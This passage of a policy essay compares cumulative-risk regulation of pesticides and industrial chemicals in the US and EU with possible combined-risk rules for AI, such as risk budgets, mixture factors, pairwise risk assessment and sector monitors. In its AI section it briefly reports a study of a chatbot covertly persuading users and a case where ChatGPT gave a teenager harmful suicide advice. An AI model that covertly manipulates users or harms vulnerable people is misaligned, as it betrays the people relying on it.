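Suppose that in one day someone takes in 0.1 micrograms of methamidophos per kilogram of body weight, 3 micrograms of a pesticide a tenth as potent, and 0.2 micrograms of one twice as potent. These count as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 micrograms, so the combined dose is equivalent to 0.8 micrograms of methamidophos. If 80 micrograms slightly reduces the enzyme's activity in rats, the person has a hundredfold safety margin. Assessed separately, the three pesticides would have had margins of 800, about 270 and 200. The method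 assumes dose addition, which the EPA considered reasonable at relatively low exposures.

The assessment's effect is harder to establish. The EPA announced the final version, *Organophosphate Pesticides (OP) Cumulative Assessment* (2006), on 2 August, one day before the ten-year deadline. It concluded that the remaining uses, with the restrictions the EPA had already imposed, together met the Act's safety standard. Some of the largest cuts in exposure had come from reviews of single pesticides. In 2000, for example, manufacturers agreed to end almost all household uses of chlorpyrifos and diazinon. American use of organophosphate insecticides fell from about 70 million pounds in 2000 to 20 million in 2012, but farmers were also switching to newer products, so the group assessment can't account for the whole decline.

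The assessment therefore seems to have mainly confirmed that the separate restrictions had gone far enough, which was useful because the separate reviews could not have shown this. But it measured only the effect on the enzyme. Later studies linked chlorpyrifos to problems with children's brain development, possibly at exposures too low to affect the enzyme much, and the EPA spent years in court over whether to allow the pesticide on food.

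### Europe's fifteen-year wait

Under the EU's 2005 regulation on pesticide residues, limits should reflect people's exposure to combinations of pesticides, including their "cumulative and possible aggregate and synergistic effects". But as More and colleagues point out, the regulation also called for further work to develop a method for this. Regulators therefore had a duty they did not yet know how to carry out, with no deadline for developing the method.

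According to *Chemical mixtures*, a page from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the agency reviewed possible methods in 2008 and presented a way to group pesticides in 2013. In 2016 it took part in a test of the software, which estimates how exposure varies across a population by repeatedly combining records of what people eat with measurements of residues in food. EFSA's first two assessments appeared in April 2020, fifteen years after the regulation. One covered two long-term effects on the thyroid, and the other covered two short-term effects on the nervous system.

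The European Commission and the member states had decided that the combined margin should be at least 100 for 99.9% of people. EFSA concluded, "with varying degrees of certainty", that every population group it studied met that standard. In 2021 it reached similar conclusions about long-term effects on the nervous system, and in 2022 about harm to embryos. It also found no significant change in exposure between 2014–2016 and 2016–2018, and suggested that repeating the assessments every three years would be enough.

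EFSA groups pesticides more broadly than the EPA does. When it lacks data on mechanisms, it groups pesticides that cause the same harm, so a group can include chemicals that act in different ways, like the four that disrupted male development in rats. But each kind of harm needs a separate assessment, in which EFSA's scientists have to identify the relevant effects, decide which pesticides cause them and how strongly, estimate people's exposure, and calculate the risk.

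To reduce the work, EFSA screened 350 substances and 16 organs in 2024. It concluded that about 70% of the organs needed no further assessment because combined residues were unlikely to harm them. It has since grouped the pesticides that affect the liver, kidneys and reproduction, but has not published final risk estimates for these groups. EFSA aims to complete the necessary assessments by 2030, 25 years after the regulation.

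The regulation's reference to synergy has had less effect. EFSA assumes dose addition unless it has evidence that particular chemicals interact. In May 2024 the European Parliament asked EFSA to review methods for assessing long-term harm from pesticides, especially harm caused by interactions between ingredients. EFSA has since published a draft for comment.

So far, none of these assessments has found a combined exposure that called for action. This supports the view that separate limits can be safe together if each has a wide margin. But the assessments cover only pesticides in food, and only some organs. The results may differ when a group includes chemicals regulated under other laws. *Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial* (Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues, 2025) cites an assessment of falling sperm quality that combined bisphenols, dioxins, phthalates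 and the painkiller paracetamol. People's combined exposures were 5 to 100 times the acceptable total.

### A factor of 5 for industrial chemicals

REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals, covers tens of thousands of substances, far too many for assessments like EFSA's. The European Commission's 2020 chemicals strategy therefore proposed a *mixture assessment factor*, a number by which regulators would divide the permitted exposure to each substance to allow for exposure to the others.

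Under REACH, a substance's risk quotient is its exposure divided by the level considered safe. This quotient is one term of the hazard index. Quotients of up to 1 are currently acceptable. A factor of 5 would lower the maximum to 0.2. The following figures are invented.

| Substance | Risk quotient now | With a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 |
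| D | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.30 | 0.70 |

All five substances now comply, although their total is too high. Under the factor, the makers of A and B would have to reduce exposure, for instance by cutting emissions, while the makers of C, D and E could carry on as before. Backhaus and colleagues compare the total to a "risk cup" that all the substances share, an image borrowed from the EPA's pesticide programme.

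A factor of 5 is always enough for five substances, because five quotients of 0.2 add up to 1, but it may not be enough for more. Ten substances with quotients of 0.3 have a total of 3, which the factor would reduce only to 2. Twenty substances with quotients of 0.15 also total 3, and the factor wouldn't affect any of them because each is already below 0.2. Yet it would force a substance with a quotient of 0.9 down to 0.2 even if people never encountered it with anything else. Proposed factors range from 5 to 100. Backhaus and colleagues would start with 5 and revise it as data accumulate.

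Backhaus and colleagues also reply to two scientific objections. The first is that when chemicals act independently, doses that are truly harmless alone stay harmless together. They answer that researchers have rarely shown that real mixtures meet the conditions for independent action. The second is that existing safety margins leave enough room for mixtures, but they think those margins barely cover single chemicals. Several of these scientists, including Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, produced much of the mixture research on which the case for the factor depends. But others support the proposal too, including more than 250 academic scientists and the governments of Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Luxembourg, which backed it in December 2024.

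Industry's objections are mostly about cost and competitiveness. SCI's *EU REACH regulation* reports the German chemical industry association's argument that REACH is already among the world's strictest chemical laws and that companies need less bureaucracy. *Too little, too late*, from the environmental group EEB, disputes the size of the burden, citing figures from Cefic, the European industry association, in which REACH accounts for less than 3% of the industry's regulatory costs. It also says that the Commission was considering a factor only for chemicals produced in large volumes, as Cefic wanted. That version would affect fewer companies, but production volume is a poor guide to risk, since even small amounts of a very potent chemical can add much of the total risk.

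In September 2025 the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of draft laws, rejected a first version of the REACH revision. The following March, Weizman (2026) reported in *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules* that the Commission was preparing to change REACH without involving the European Parliament, as its priorities moved from the environment to competitiveness. On 27 April the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, announced that there would be no full revision. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), she thought it wrong to reopen the law when companies needed legal certainty.

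Lobbying may have contributed to the suspension of the REACH reform. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports a campaign group's count that Commission members held 93 meetings with industry and 14 with civil society. But industry would probably want more meetings about a law that regulates it, and the count doesn't show why the Commission changed its mind.

The mixture assessment factor is not part of EU law, and the Commission has no plan to propose a full revision of REACH that could include it. The Commission can still amend REACH's technical annexes through a committee of member states. Lorusso's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026) said in September that it was unclear which changes the Commission would pursue through the annexes. A few weeks earlier, the European Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical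 mixtures* (2026) had publicised the case for the factor but said that no major changes to REACH were likely soon.

### Do a few chemicals cause most of the risk?

Another objection to regulating whole mixtures is that one or two substances often account for most of the risk. If so, regulators might do better to find those substances and restrict them. Toxicologists examine this with the *maximum cumulative ratio*, which González Combarros and colleagues describe as a way to tell whether one component or several dominate the risk. It is the hazard index divided by the largest single quotient:

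$$MCR = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} RQ_i}{\max_i RQ_i}$$

The ratio is close to 1 when one substance contributes nearly all of the hazard index, and it equals the number of substances when they all contribute equally. For the five substances in the table, it is 1.30 ÷ 0.60, or about 2.2. For ten substances at 30% of their limits, it is 10. The ratio also limits how much risk a regulator can miss by looking at substances separately. If the ratio is 2 and every substance is within its limit, the hazard index can't be higher than 2.

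Price and Han, then at the chemical company Dow, proposed the ratio in 2011. They applied it to mixtures of up to 81 compounds and found that one or two compounds dominated the mixtures with the highest hazard indices. In 2016 Vallotton and Price applied the ratio to pesticides in 3,099 samples of American surface water. For 92.3% of the samples, assessing the pesticides together gave the same result as checking each one separately. Either there was no sign of short-term danger to wildlife, or at least one pesticide exceeded its own threshold. In the other 7.7%, about 240 samples, only the combined assessment suggested a possible problem. A closer look removed some of these samples from the list and showed that very few pesticides were responsible for the rest.

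This is good evidence that separate limits catch most of the problems in such samples. But it doesn't show that regulators can skip the combined assessment, because a substance can dominate a mixture while staying within its own limit. Substance A in the table contributes almost half of an excessive total, yet its quotient is only 0.60, so someone checking it alone would have no reason to restrict it.

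The ratio also leaves out chemicals that researchers haven't measured or whose toxicity they don't know. Backhaus and colleagues say that unidentified chemicals may cause more than 90% of the toxic effects that tests detect in samples of water, blood and tissue. And the ratio wouldn't single out a chemical like piperonyl butoxide, which may have a tiny quotient but make another chemical more toxic.

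The finding that a few chemicals dominate is a better argument for a small mixture assessment factor than for no factor, since the factor already requires no cuts from minor contributors. Suppose one substance has a quotient of 0.9 and all the others together add 0.3. Cutting the largest to 0.7 would bring the total down to 1, but a factor of 5 would require cutting it to 0.2. Where regulators can identify the main contributors, restricting them may achieve the same protection at lower cost.

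### A synergy claim in a patent application

Dose addition, the mixture assessment factor and the maximum cumulative ratio leave out interactions between chemicals. The herbicide Enlist Duo raised the question of what a regulator should do when a company claims that a product's ingredients strengthen one another's effects.

Dow designed Enlist Duo, a mix of two older weedkillers, glyphosate and 2,4-D, for genetically engineered crops. The EPA approved it for maize and soybeans in six states in October 2014 and nine more in 2015. To protect wild plants, farmers had to leave the last 30 feet of the field unsprayed on the downwind side wherever a sensitive area lay beyond it. Environmental groups challenged the approval in court.

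While the case was under way, the EPA discovered that Dow had claimed "synergistic herbicidal weed control" in patent applications for the product, as AgriBusiness Global's *EPA Pulls Dow Enlist Duo Registration* reports. Dow hadn't told the EPA this when seeking approval. If the mixture killed weeds more effectively than expected from its separate ingredients, it might also kill wild plants beyond the unsprayed strip. The EPA asked Dow for its data in October 2015. The next month, it asked the court to return the decision for reconsideration and cancel the approval in the meantime.

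On 25 January 2016 the court granted the EPA's request to reconsider the approval but refused its request to cancel it. The product therefore remained legally approved, although the EPA was no longer sure that it was safe. *Ninth Circuit Denies EPA Motion for Vacatur, Grants EPA Motion for Remand* (Campbell and Burchi, 2016) reports that Dow had consented to the reconsideration but opposed cancellation, arguing that the EPA was trying to avoid its normal procedure for withdrawing a pesticide. Dow also said it was willing to stop sales.

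In November the EPA (2016) concluded from further data that the two ingredients were not synergistic, meaning the combination was no more toxic to plants than expected. It then proposed to extend the approval. In January 2017 it allowed Enlist Duo in 34 states and added cotton to the list of crops.

Environmental groups sued again, and in *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020) the Ninth Circuit once more left the approval in place. But it told the EPA to properly examine how killing milkweed in the treated fields would affect monarch butterflies. The court rejected as speculative the argument that the EPA should also have considered synergy with glufosinate, a weedkiller that farmers might add to Enlist Duo. The mistake the court did find concerned the effects of 2,4-D, and the EPA could have avoided it without studying any mixture.

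The EPA also learned that other companies had claimed synergy in patents without telling the agency. The EPA's *Pesticides; Interim Process for Evaluating Potential Synergistic Effects of Pesticides* (2019) describes the procedure the agency has generally followed since 2016. A company that wants approval for a new active ingredient searches for American patents that claim synergy, decides which are relevant to ecological risk, reports the test data and checks whether the effect is statistically significant. The EPA then reviews the results.

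Many synergy claims in patents fail at an early stage. In the first eight cases, the EPA (2017) found that most patents contained nothing relevant. Some used words associated with synergy without claiming it, and others gave no test data. Patent examiners assess whether an invention is new and not obvious, not whether a mixture will harm wildlife. Companies also have reason to emphasise synergy to the patent office but little reason to mention it to the EPA.

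By September 2019, companies had submitted patent data for 24 new ingredients. Three cases needed further testing, but none changed the EPA's risk assessment. WSSA's *Weed Science Societies Comment on EPA's Interim Process* (2023) cites the same 24 cases and says that the EPA should stop the reviews if they prove useless. The EPA suggested that each review might take an applicant 80 to 240 hours, so 24 reviews would take one person roughly one to three years. That seems a modest amount of work for checking 24 new pesticides, given what it costs to develop one.

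Twenty-four reviews are also too few to show that the search is pointless. If 5% of new ingredients needed a different risk assessment, there would be about a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) that 24 reviews would find none of them. And the procedure covers only combinations that someone thought worth patenting, which leaves out most mixtures that form by chance in soil and water.

### Grouping, defaults, delay and cost

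A narrow group of chemicals makes the calculation more reliable but can leave out part of the harm. The EPA had good reason to add organophosphate exposures together because these pesticides all block the same enzyme, but its assessment did not cover other pesticides that damage nerves in different ways. EFSA's broader groups include more of the relevant chemicals, but the agency has to rely more on dose addition where the mechanisms are unknown. A mixture assessment factor needs no groups, so regulators could apply it immediately to thousands of substances, including some that share no endpoint with any other.

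Regulators could act without testing every combination because they assumed dose addition until someone produced evidence against it. But this works only if the evidence reaches them. The company that made Enlist Duo had claimed to another government office that the product's ingredients interacted, and the EPA learned of the claim only after approving the product. Requiring companies to disclose such claims would cost much less than testing every pair of chemicals, and it would put the work on the people most likely to have the data.

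The American assessment took ten years and the first European results took fifteen, perhaps partly because Congress set a deadline. The EPA also started with a well-understood group, while EFSA tried to build a method that would work for many kinds of harm. During those fifteen years, limits on each pesticide still protected Europeans, and the results published so far suggest that those limits were mostly adequate. But people who worried about mixtures in 2010 had no official assessment that could confirm or ease their concerns.

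The programmes also place their costs on different groups. Cumulative assessments take years of official scientists' time, and companies pay only if the results lead to restrictions. A mixture assessment factor would save most of that official work but require immediate changes from every manufacturer whose substance exceeded the new maximum. Those manufacturers can easily calculate what they would lose, while the benefits would be spread thinly over hundreds of millions of people, few of whom would know they had been protected. That may be one reason the EU has kept funding cumulative assessments and has not adopted a mixture assessment factor.

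## Could rules for combined risk work for AI?

To add up chemical exposures, a regulator has to know how much of each chemical people take in. A similar rule for AI would need some measure of exposure to AI. Šucha (2026) proposes one in *The silent accumulation*, which compares everyday AI to lead, which people once took in at levels that regulators considered safe. He focuses on systems that the EU AI Act treats as low-risk, such as recommendation feeds, predictive text and chat assistants. None of them seems dangerous alone, but many people use several every day for years.

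### Everyday AI as a contaminant

Šucha would measure a person's exposure along five dimensions: how often they use AI systems, for how long, how strongly the systems are designed to influence the person's thoughts and actions, how many different systems they use, and at what age. A child who spends hours a day on four personalised apps would score high on all five. But Šucha doesn't say how to weigh the dimensions against one another, so his scheme can't yet rank a teenager who spends five hours on one app against one who spends an hour on each of five.

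He also distinguishes three ways exposures might combine. Suppose an hour a day on a video feed lowers someone's score on an attention test by one point, and so does an hour with a chatbot. If the effects are additive, a person who does both loses two points. If they are synergistic, the person loses more than two. If there is a threshold, moderate users of both lose nothing, and scores fall sharply only beyond some level of total use. Researchers could distinguish these patterns by following people with different habits.

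Šucha describes possible damage to attention, emotional self-control, social connection, independent decision-making and identity. For each, he separates what studies have found from what he suspects. The evidence is best for decision-making. For example, people who rely on satellite navigation tend to have poorer spatial memory. The evidence on attention is mostly correlational, and the effects are small. Large studies of teenagers' well-being have found only weak links with digital technology. Much of this research concerns phones and social media in general, not AI.

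His larger claims are hypotheses that he labels speculative. He suggests that these effects accumulate across systems and over years, until whole populations are less able to concentrate on a complicated argument or trust their own judgement, and democracy suffers. He also lists findings that would count against these hypotheses. For example, the attention hypothesis would be weaker if heavy users' attention didn't decline over time, or if it recovered when they stopped. A public that couldn't follow an argument would have less response capacity, though none of this would be a catastrophe in itself.

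Most chemical mixtures that researchers have tested had roughly additive effects. This doesn't support the lesson Šucha takes from environmental health, that cumulative effects exceed the sum of the individual exposures. The findings give him a reason to start with his additive model, but he would need separate evidence for synergy between, say, a video feed and a chatbot.

He proposes three measures. Developers would assess how their product adds to the AI that people already use. Governments would track attention, emotional control and similar capacities by adding standard psychological tests to existing surveys such as the PISA school assessments. Economists would put a monetary value on those capacities, as a 1997 study did when it valued nature's services at $33 trillion a year. Šucha expects the value of these capacities to approach several per cent of the world economy, but gives no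 calculation.

The surveys are the most practical of the three because schools could ask pupils which apps they use, whereas a developer seldom knows what other apps its users have. But pupils who choose to use AI heavily may already have been different from the others, so researchers would have to follow the same pupils for years. Šucha allows three years for a first round of monitoring and accepts that the case for regulation will weaken if the monitoring finds nothing.

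### Whoever sets the defaults

The 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI to PFAS, the persistent industrial chemicals found in raincoats, food packaging and drinking water. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont found that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence. The essay warns that AI companies may likewise hold the best evidence about their products' slow harms and have little reason to publish it.

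Its most useful point is about the assumptions regulators make when they lack data. Suppose a dose of 100 units of a chemical causes cancer in 10% of rats, people take in 1 unit each, and people are as sensitive as rats. If risk is proportional to dose, the chemical will cause 1,000 cancers per million people. If risk rises with the square of the dose, it will cause 10. If doses below 5 units are harmless, it will cause none. All three assumptions fit the same experiment, and in the 1970s American agencies produced very different estimates from the same studies, partly for this reason.

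The essay concludes that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". In May 2025, for example, President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk, and to adopt limits based on thresholds within eighteen months. The order cited no new evidence, according to the essay, but it could change which reactors the regulator considers safe.

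Rules for combined AI risk would depend heavily on such defaults. The ten routes to catastrophe discussed earlier could have a total risk of anywhere from 0.1% to 1% a year, depending on how they were correlated. Without data on the correlation, someone has to assume a value, and that assumption determines the estimate. A company would probably prefer to assume that harms don't interact until someone proves that they do. A regulator who assumed that harms always amplify one another would also be deciding the result without evidence.

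In 1983 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended separating the job of estimating a risk from the job of deciding whether to accept it. It also wanted agencies to state their default assumptions openly. AI companies currently do both jobs themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. If one office estimated how AI harms combine and another decided what to tolerate, people could at least see whether they disagreed with the estimate or the decision.

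The essay also reports a warning from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader that ever more refined risk estimates could become a permanent reason to delay. Europe waited fifteen years for its first pesticide assessments, which suggests that his concern was justified.

### Where AI differs from chemicals

Chemicals and AI differ in some ways that the essay acknowledges. The number of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, while a small change can make an AI model much safer or more dangerous. Restricting a system that writes and answers questions can also restrict speech, which isn't a problem with weedkiller. Other differences more directly affect whether anyone can add AI harms together.

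The first is that AI harms have no agreed dose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested time as a measure of dose in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot, one of which covertly argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The subject came up slowly at first, so some people probably had very little of the covert persuasion.

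That result is reassuring about one kind of accumulation, though it concerns opinions on one policy and doesn't measure trust or the ability to agree on facts. It also shows that researchers can test whether small exposures build up without a universal unit of AI. Other harms may build up too slowly for a short test to detect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over several months and many separate chats, ChatGPT had mentioned suicide to him 1,275 times and given harmful advice. The paper notes that developers test many safeguards only on short interactions.

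No one can repeat an experiment on a society, as toxicologists could with fresh yeast. But governments can rehearse emergencies. An exercise that combined a cyberattack with a flood of faked official announcements would show whether responding to both required the same twenty officials. Chemical regulators adopted dose addition as their default without testing every mixture, but they had hundreds of experiments to support it. No comparable evidence supports a default for AI harms. An AI regulator could still adopt one as a precaution, if it said that was the reason and was ready to change the default.

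AI harms also often lack a common effect that regulators could add up. The American agency could add up the risks of organophosphates because these chemicals all block the same enzyme. Ziosi and colleagues list economic losses, deaths, loss of trust and violations of rights, and say that these may seem impossible to measure on one scale. Regulators can still borrow toxicology's practice of forming groups. Cyberattacks and failures of hospital software may belong together because they need the same emergency staff, even if nobody can say how either compares with a loss of privacy.

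People and companies change their behaviour in response to harms and rules, whereas a molecule stays just as toxic when a regulator sets a limit. The public may learn to distrust faked videos, which would make each one less harmful. Companies may look for ways around a rule. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that over the past two years all three of the leading developers have weakened their own safety promises or found ways round them. Chemical companies adapt too. When customers began to avoid bisphenol A, some manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, a close relative that also imitates oestrogen. A limit on a whole group of substances with the same effect is harder to evade, and the same should be true of AI systems.

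The last difference is speed. Europe's pesticide assessments should finish 25 years after the law that called for them, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. An exact assessment of today's models would be obsolete before anyone finished it, so the case for a rough default is stronger for AI than for chemicals. Speed also helps, because a company needs only an afternoon to withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, whereas PFAS will stay in the water for generations. But if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, nobody can recall them.

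### A budget for total risk

A government could decide how much risk it would accept altogether and divide that among the sources. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, worked out a version of this for the parts of a single AI system: its data ($D$), hardware ($H$) and models ($M$). If $R$ is the estimated risk from each part and $B$ is its share of the budget, the system passes when

$$R_D + R_H + R_M \le B_D + B_H + B_M$$

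Suppose every share is 1 and the estimated risks are 1.4, 0.9 and 0.5. The total is 2.8, so the system passes a pooled limit of 3 even though the risk from its data, 1.4, is above its share. It would fail if each share were enforced separately. If the shares add up to a safe total, enforcing them separately is therefore at least as safe as pooling them, but pooling gives the developer more freedom to choose which risks to reduce.

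Banerjee and Raju designed their budget for one system. A budget for society would have to bind every developer whose models added to the risk. It would help regulators detect when many tolerable risks add up to an intolerable total, which separate agencies miss. It would be less effective for interactions, because Banerjee and Raju count any risk from an interaction as part of the risk from the components, and this works only if whoever makes the estimate has noticed the interaction.

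The main objection is that nobody can measure the risks being combined. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their method needs an agreed measure of harm. Another objection is that pooling could let a developer offset a higher chance of a pandemic with fewer breaches of privacy. A regulator could prevent this by capping each of the worst dangers separately, as well as capping the total. If five companies shared a risk budget and a sixth entered the market, either the five would have to cut their risks or the total would have to rise.

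A strict budget would be very hard to meet on present estimates. Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts to assume that companies and governments had taken cost-effective precautions. The experts still gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and five of them more than 10%. If those figures are roughly right, each risk alone would exceed a total budget of 1%. The government would have to impose very expensive precautions, stop some kinds of development or admit that it was accepting more than 1%. Perhaps the budget's main value would be to make the government choose publicly among these options.

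### Stricter limits as a margin

The EU considered a mixture assessment factor for chemicals because the factor could be applied without estimating the combined risk. An AI version would tighten the limit on each system by a fixed factor to leave room for harm from other systems. Suppose a regulator allows a bank's fraud software to freeze the accounts of one in a thousand innocent customers. A factor of 5 would reduce that to one in five thousand, assuming that the same customers also deal with automated systems at an insurer, a landlord and a welfare office.

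This would bind every company whose product exceeded the new limit, including companies unaware of one another. It would reduce some accumulated risk without requiring anyone to study how the risks accumulate. As with chemicals, it would not address a large number of very small contributions, and a strong interaction could make it inadequate.

The main objection is that the factor is arbitrary and would burden useful products whose errors never combine with anything. It is also hard to apply to some AI limits. Frozen accounts are easy to count, but it is unclear what a fifth of the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would be. For such dangers, the closest equivalent is to require safeguards earlier, for instance once a model can help with some of the steps. The EU's Code of Practice already requires a safety margin for errors in testing a single model, and Ziosi and colleagues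 report that developers often fail to include one. An outside body would probably have to set a margin that accounts for other companies' models. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the regulator, not the manufacturer, decides what rate of catastrophic accidents is acceptable.

### Protecting response capacity first

A government could give priority to harms that make it worse at dealing with the others. The 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues form 276 pairs, but the government would need only 24 assessments to check whether each risk damages its ability to respond. Cedergreen's proposal to screen chemicals for their effect on the body's defences saves work in the same way.

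Such a policy would mostly bind the government. It would have to protect emergency communications, keep enough trained staff for two crises at once, and check whether its hospitals and power companies depended on the same AI model. Companies that supplied AI to those services would face stricter rules than those that supplied the same AI to a video game studio. The policy would catch interactions that pass through weakened institutions, which Bales emphasises, but would miss interactions between two technical capabilities inside a single AI system.

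The main danger of a policy to protect a country's ability to respond to crises is that a government could use it to suppress dissent, by calling criticism disinformation and claiming that silencing it protects that ability. Stopping protests might also make the government look more capable by its own measures. The risk is smaller if the policy strengthens defences without restricting what people may say. Backup radio networks and independent courts help in many kinds of crisis, and neither requires an official to decide which opinions are harmful. But independent courts sometimes slow the government down, so a country would score lower for having them if response capacity were measured only by speed, even though they are one of the main protections against dictatorship.

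### Checking risks in pairs

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which traces the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely and how serious each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a workbook for AI. Assessors review a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, and access to tools and data, as well as the parts of society it could affect. For each, they write scenarios that lead step by step to harm, and rate the likelihood and severity in broad bands because nobody knows enough to give precise probabilities.

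Assessors can then consider these features in pairs, asking whether the two together would open a new route to harm, amplify a known risk or change its nature. Wisakanto and colleagues give an example with three features: skill at logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity, and privileged access to a computer system. Together these could allow a sophisticated attack that no two of them would make possible, so checking pairs could miss it. For combinations of three or more, the researchers recommend working from known and imagined threats, since checking every combination would be impractical. Thirty features, for example, form 435 pairs but 4,060 groups of three.

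Nobody is currently required to use the method. It is a spreadsheet in early testing, and the check on pairs is optional even for people who use it. A regulator could make the method compulsory for developers of the most capable models, at little cost compared with training such a model. It would catch dangerous combinations within one system before release. It wouldn't show how that system might combine with a competitor's unless assessors included the competitor's system in their scenarios.

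The main weakness is that the results depend on what the assessors can imagine. Filling in 435 boxes may also make a team overconfident. Wisakanto and colleagues reduce the first problem by having several people make estimates and explain their differences. They also warn that a single score for the whole system would hide how its risks differ and interact, and they prefer separate totals for different kinds of damage to society.

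Some AI dangers need rules for combined risk more than others. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes the misuse of AI to make biological weapons as a linear risk, in which one step leads directly to the next. Ordinary risk management suits this kind of risk. Where causes feed back on one another, Chin recommends methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe decisions and missing controls even when every part is working. It would suit the case of five banks whose shared AI system freezes accounts exactly as its supplier intends. Chin also distinguishes second-order effects, such as political instability that follows mass unemployment. Tests before release are unlikely to reveal these effects, so someone has to monitor for them afterwards.

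### Regulating the whole company

A developer may have two models that are dangerous only together. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine one model that can act skilfully on its own but knows nothing secret about biological weapons, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. Both might pass if each were tested separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the company and consider all its risky activities together, including how it guards its research and whom it hires.

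As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. In 2025 they expected five to ten American firms to be at the frontier. Spending is a crude measure, but it goes out of date more slowly than the computing power used to train a model, which many proposals rely on. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, almost certainly fell below the threshold in a Californian bill of that year, yet it was better at programming than many larger models. A rule triggered by dangerous behaviour would give companies a reason not to look for that behaviour.

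Covered companies might have to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they had found. They couldn't avoid this by calling a model an update to an old one, because the duty wouldn't depend on what counts as a new model. The reports could therefore reveal small increases that add up, which a comparison with only the previous model would miss.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators have long experience with that trick, and that so few firms are involved that it would be obvious. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller companies, and they admit they have no very good answer to it. They also leave open what the companies should have to do, which could range from publishing reports to inspections like those at nuclear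 power stations.

Even if regulators assessed each company as a whole, ten companies could each pass while their combined effect on jobs or elections was too large. One body responsible for all of them would be better placed to notice this. A 2026 article in Lawfare describes a proposal, under consideration in the US executive branch, for an industry organisation whose rules would legally bind every leading developer. A government agency would supervise the organisation. The usual criticisms of such a body are that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling. Capture seems the greater worry here, because the organisation's members would be estimating the combined risk of their own products.

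### Monitors in every sector

Kasirzadeh proposes two levels of oversight. For accumulative risk, separate bodies would each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. For decisive risk, she wants central control of the most advanced AI, including international monitoring, strict rules for development and joint plans for emergencies.

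The sector monitors would mainly impose duties on public agencies, which would have to share data they now keep to themselves. If hospitals, banks and power companies each reported a few AI failures in the same month, each sector's regulator might think its own few not worth investigating. But if all the failures involved the same model, a shared list would reveal a common cause that no regulator could have seen alone. The monitors would also cover simple and old AI systems, which rules for leading developers don't cover.

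Kasirzadeh doesn't say what level of disruption should trigger action, or who would have the power to act. Britain's central risk team had little such power. A network of monitors would need at least the right to demand an answer from the responsible agency. The network would also have to work with the central body, which might be the only one that knew a new model was about to reach every sector at once.

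### Are rules about combined risk too vague to enforce?

Critics of such rules have plenty of evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul all call for assessments of large-scale risk but largely leave the methods undefined. Without defined methods, a company can't know whether it has met a duty to keep overall risk "acceptable", and a court would struggle to decide.

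Vague rules also give officials power. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of advanced models using criteria it hasn't specified. A government that can block any model for unstated reasons can also favour its friends. A vague rule about combined risk could therefore increase the concentration of power, one of the harms it was supposed to limit.

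The best answer is to turn the general aim into tasks an inspector can check. A law could require a developer to state which interactions it considered and why it dismissed any of them. It could also require hospitals and banks to register which AI model they rely on, and agencies to hold a joint exercise every year. An inspector wouldn't need to know how close society is to collapse to check whether they had done these things. The American pesticide law followed a similar course. The duty to consider pesticides together was unclear in 1996, but officials could calculate the combined risk once they had chosen a group, an index chemical and a formula.

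Checkable tasks can become paperwork, though, and a company could fill in every form while ignoring an interaction its own staff had warned about. Penalties for concealing known interactions and access for independent assessors would help, but some judgement would still be needed. Courts already judge whether a company took "reasonable care", a standard that is also vague because legislators can't list every careless act in advance. Judging a company's care afterwards works tolerably well for accidents but is less suited to catastrophes, so the tasks that companies must complete beforehand matter more for AI than for most products.

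### False alarms and missed interactions

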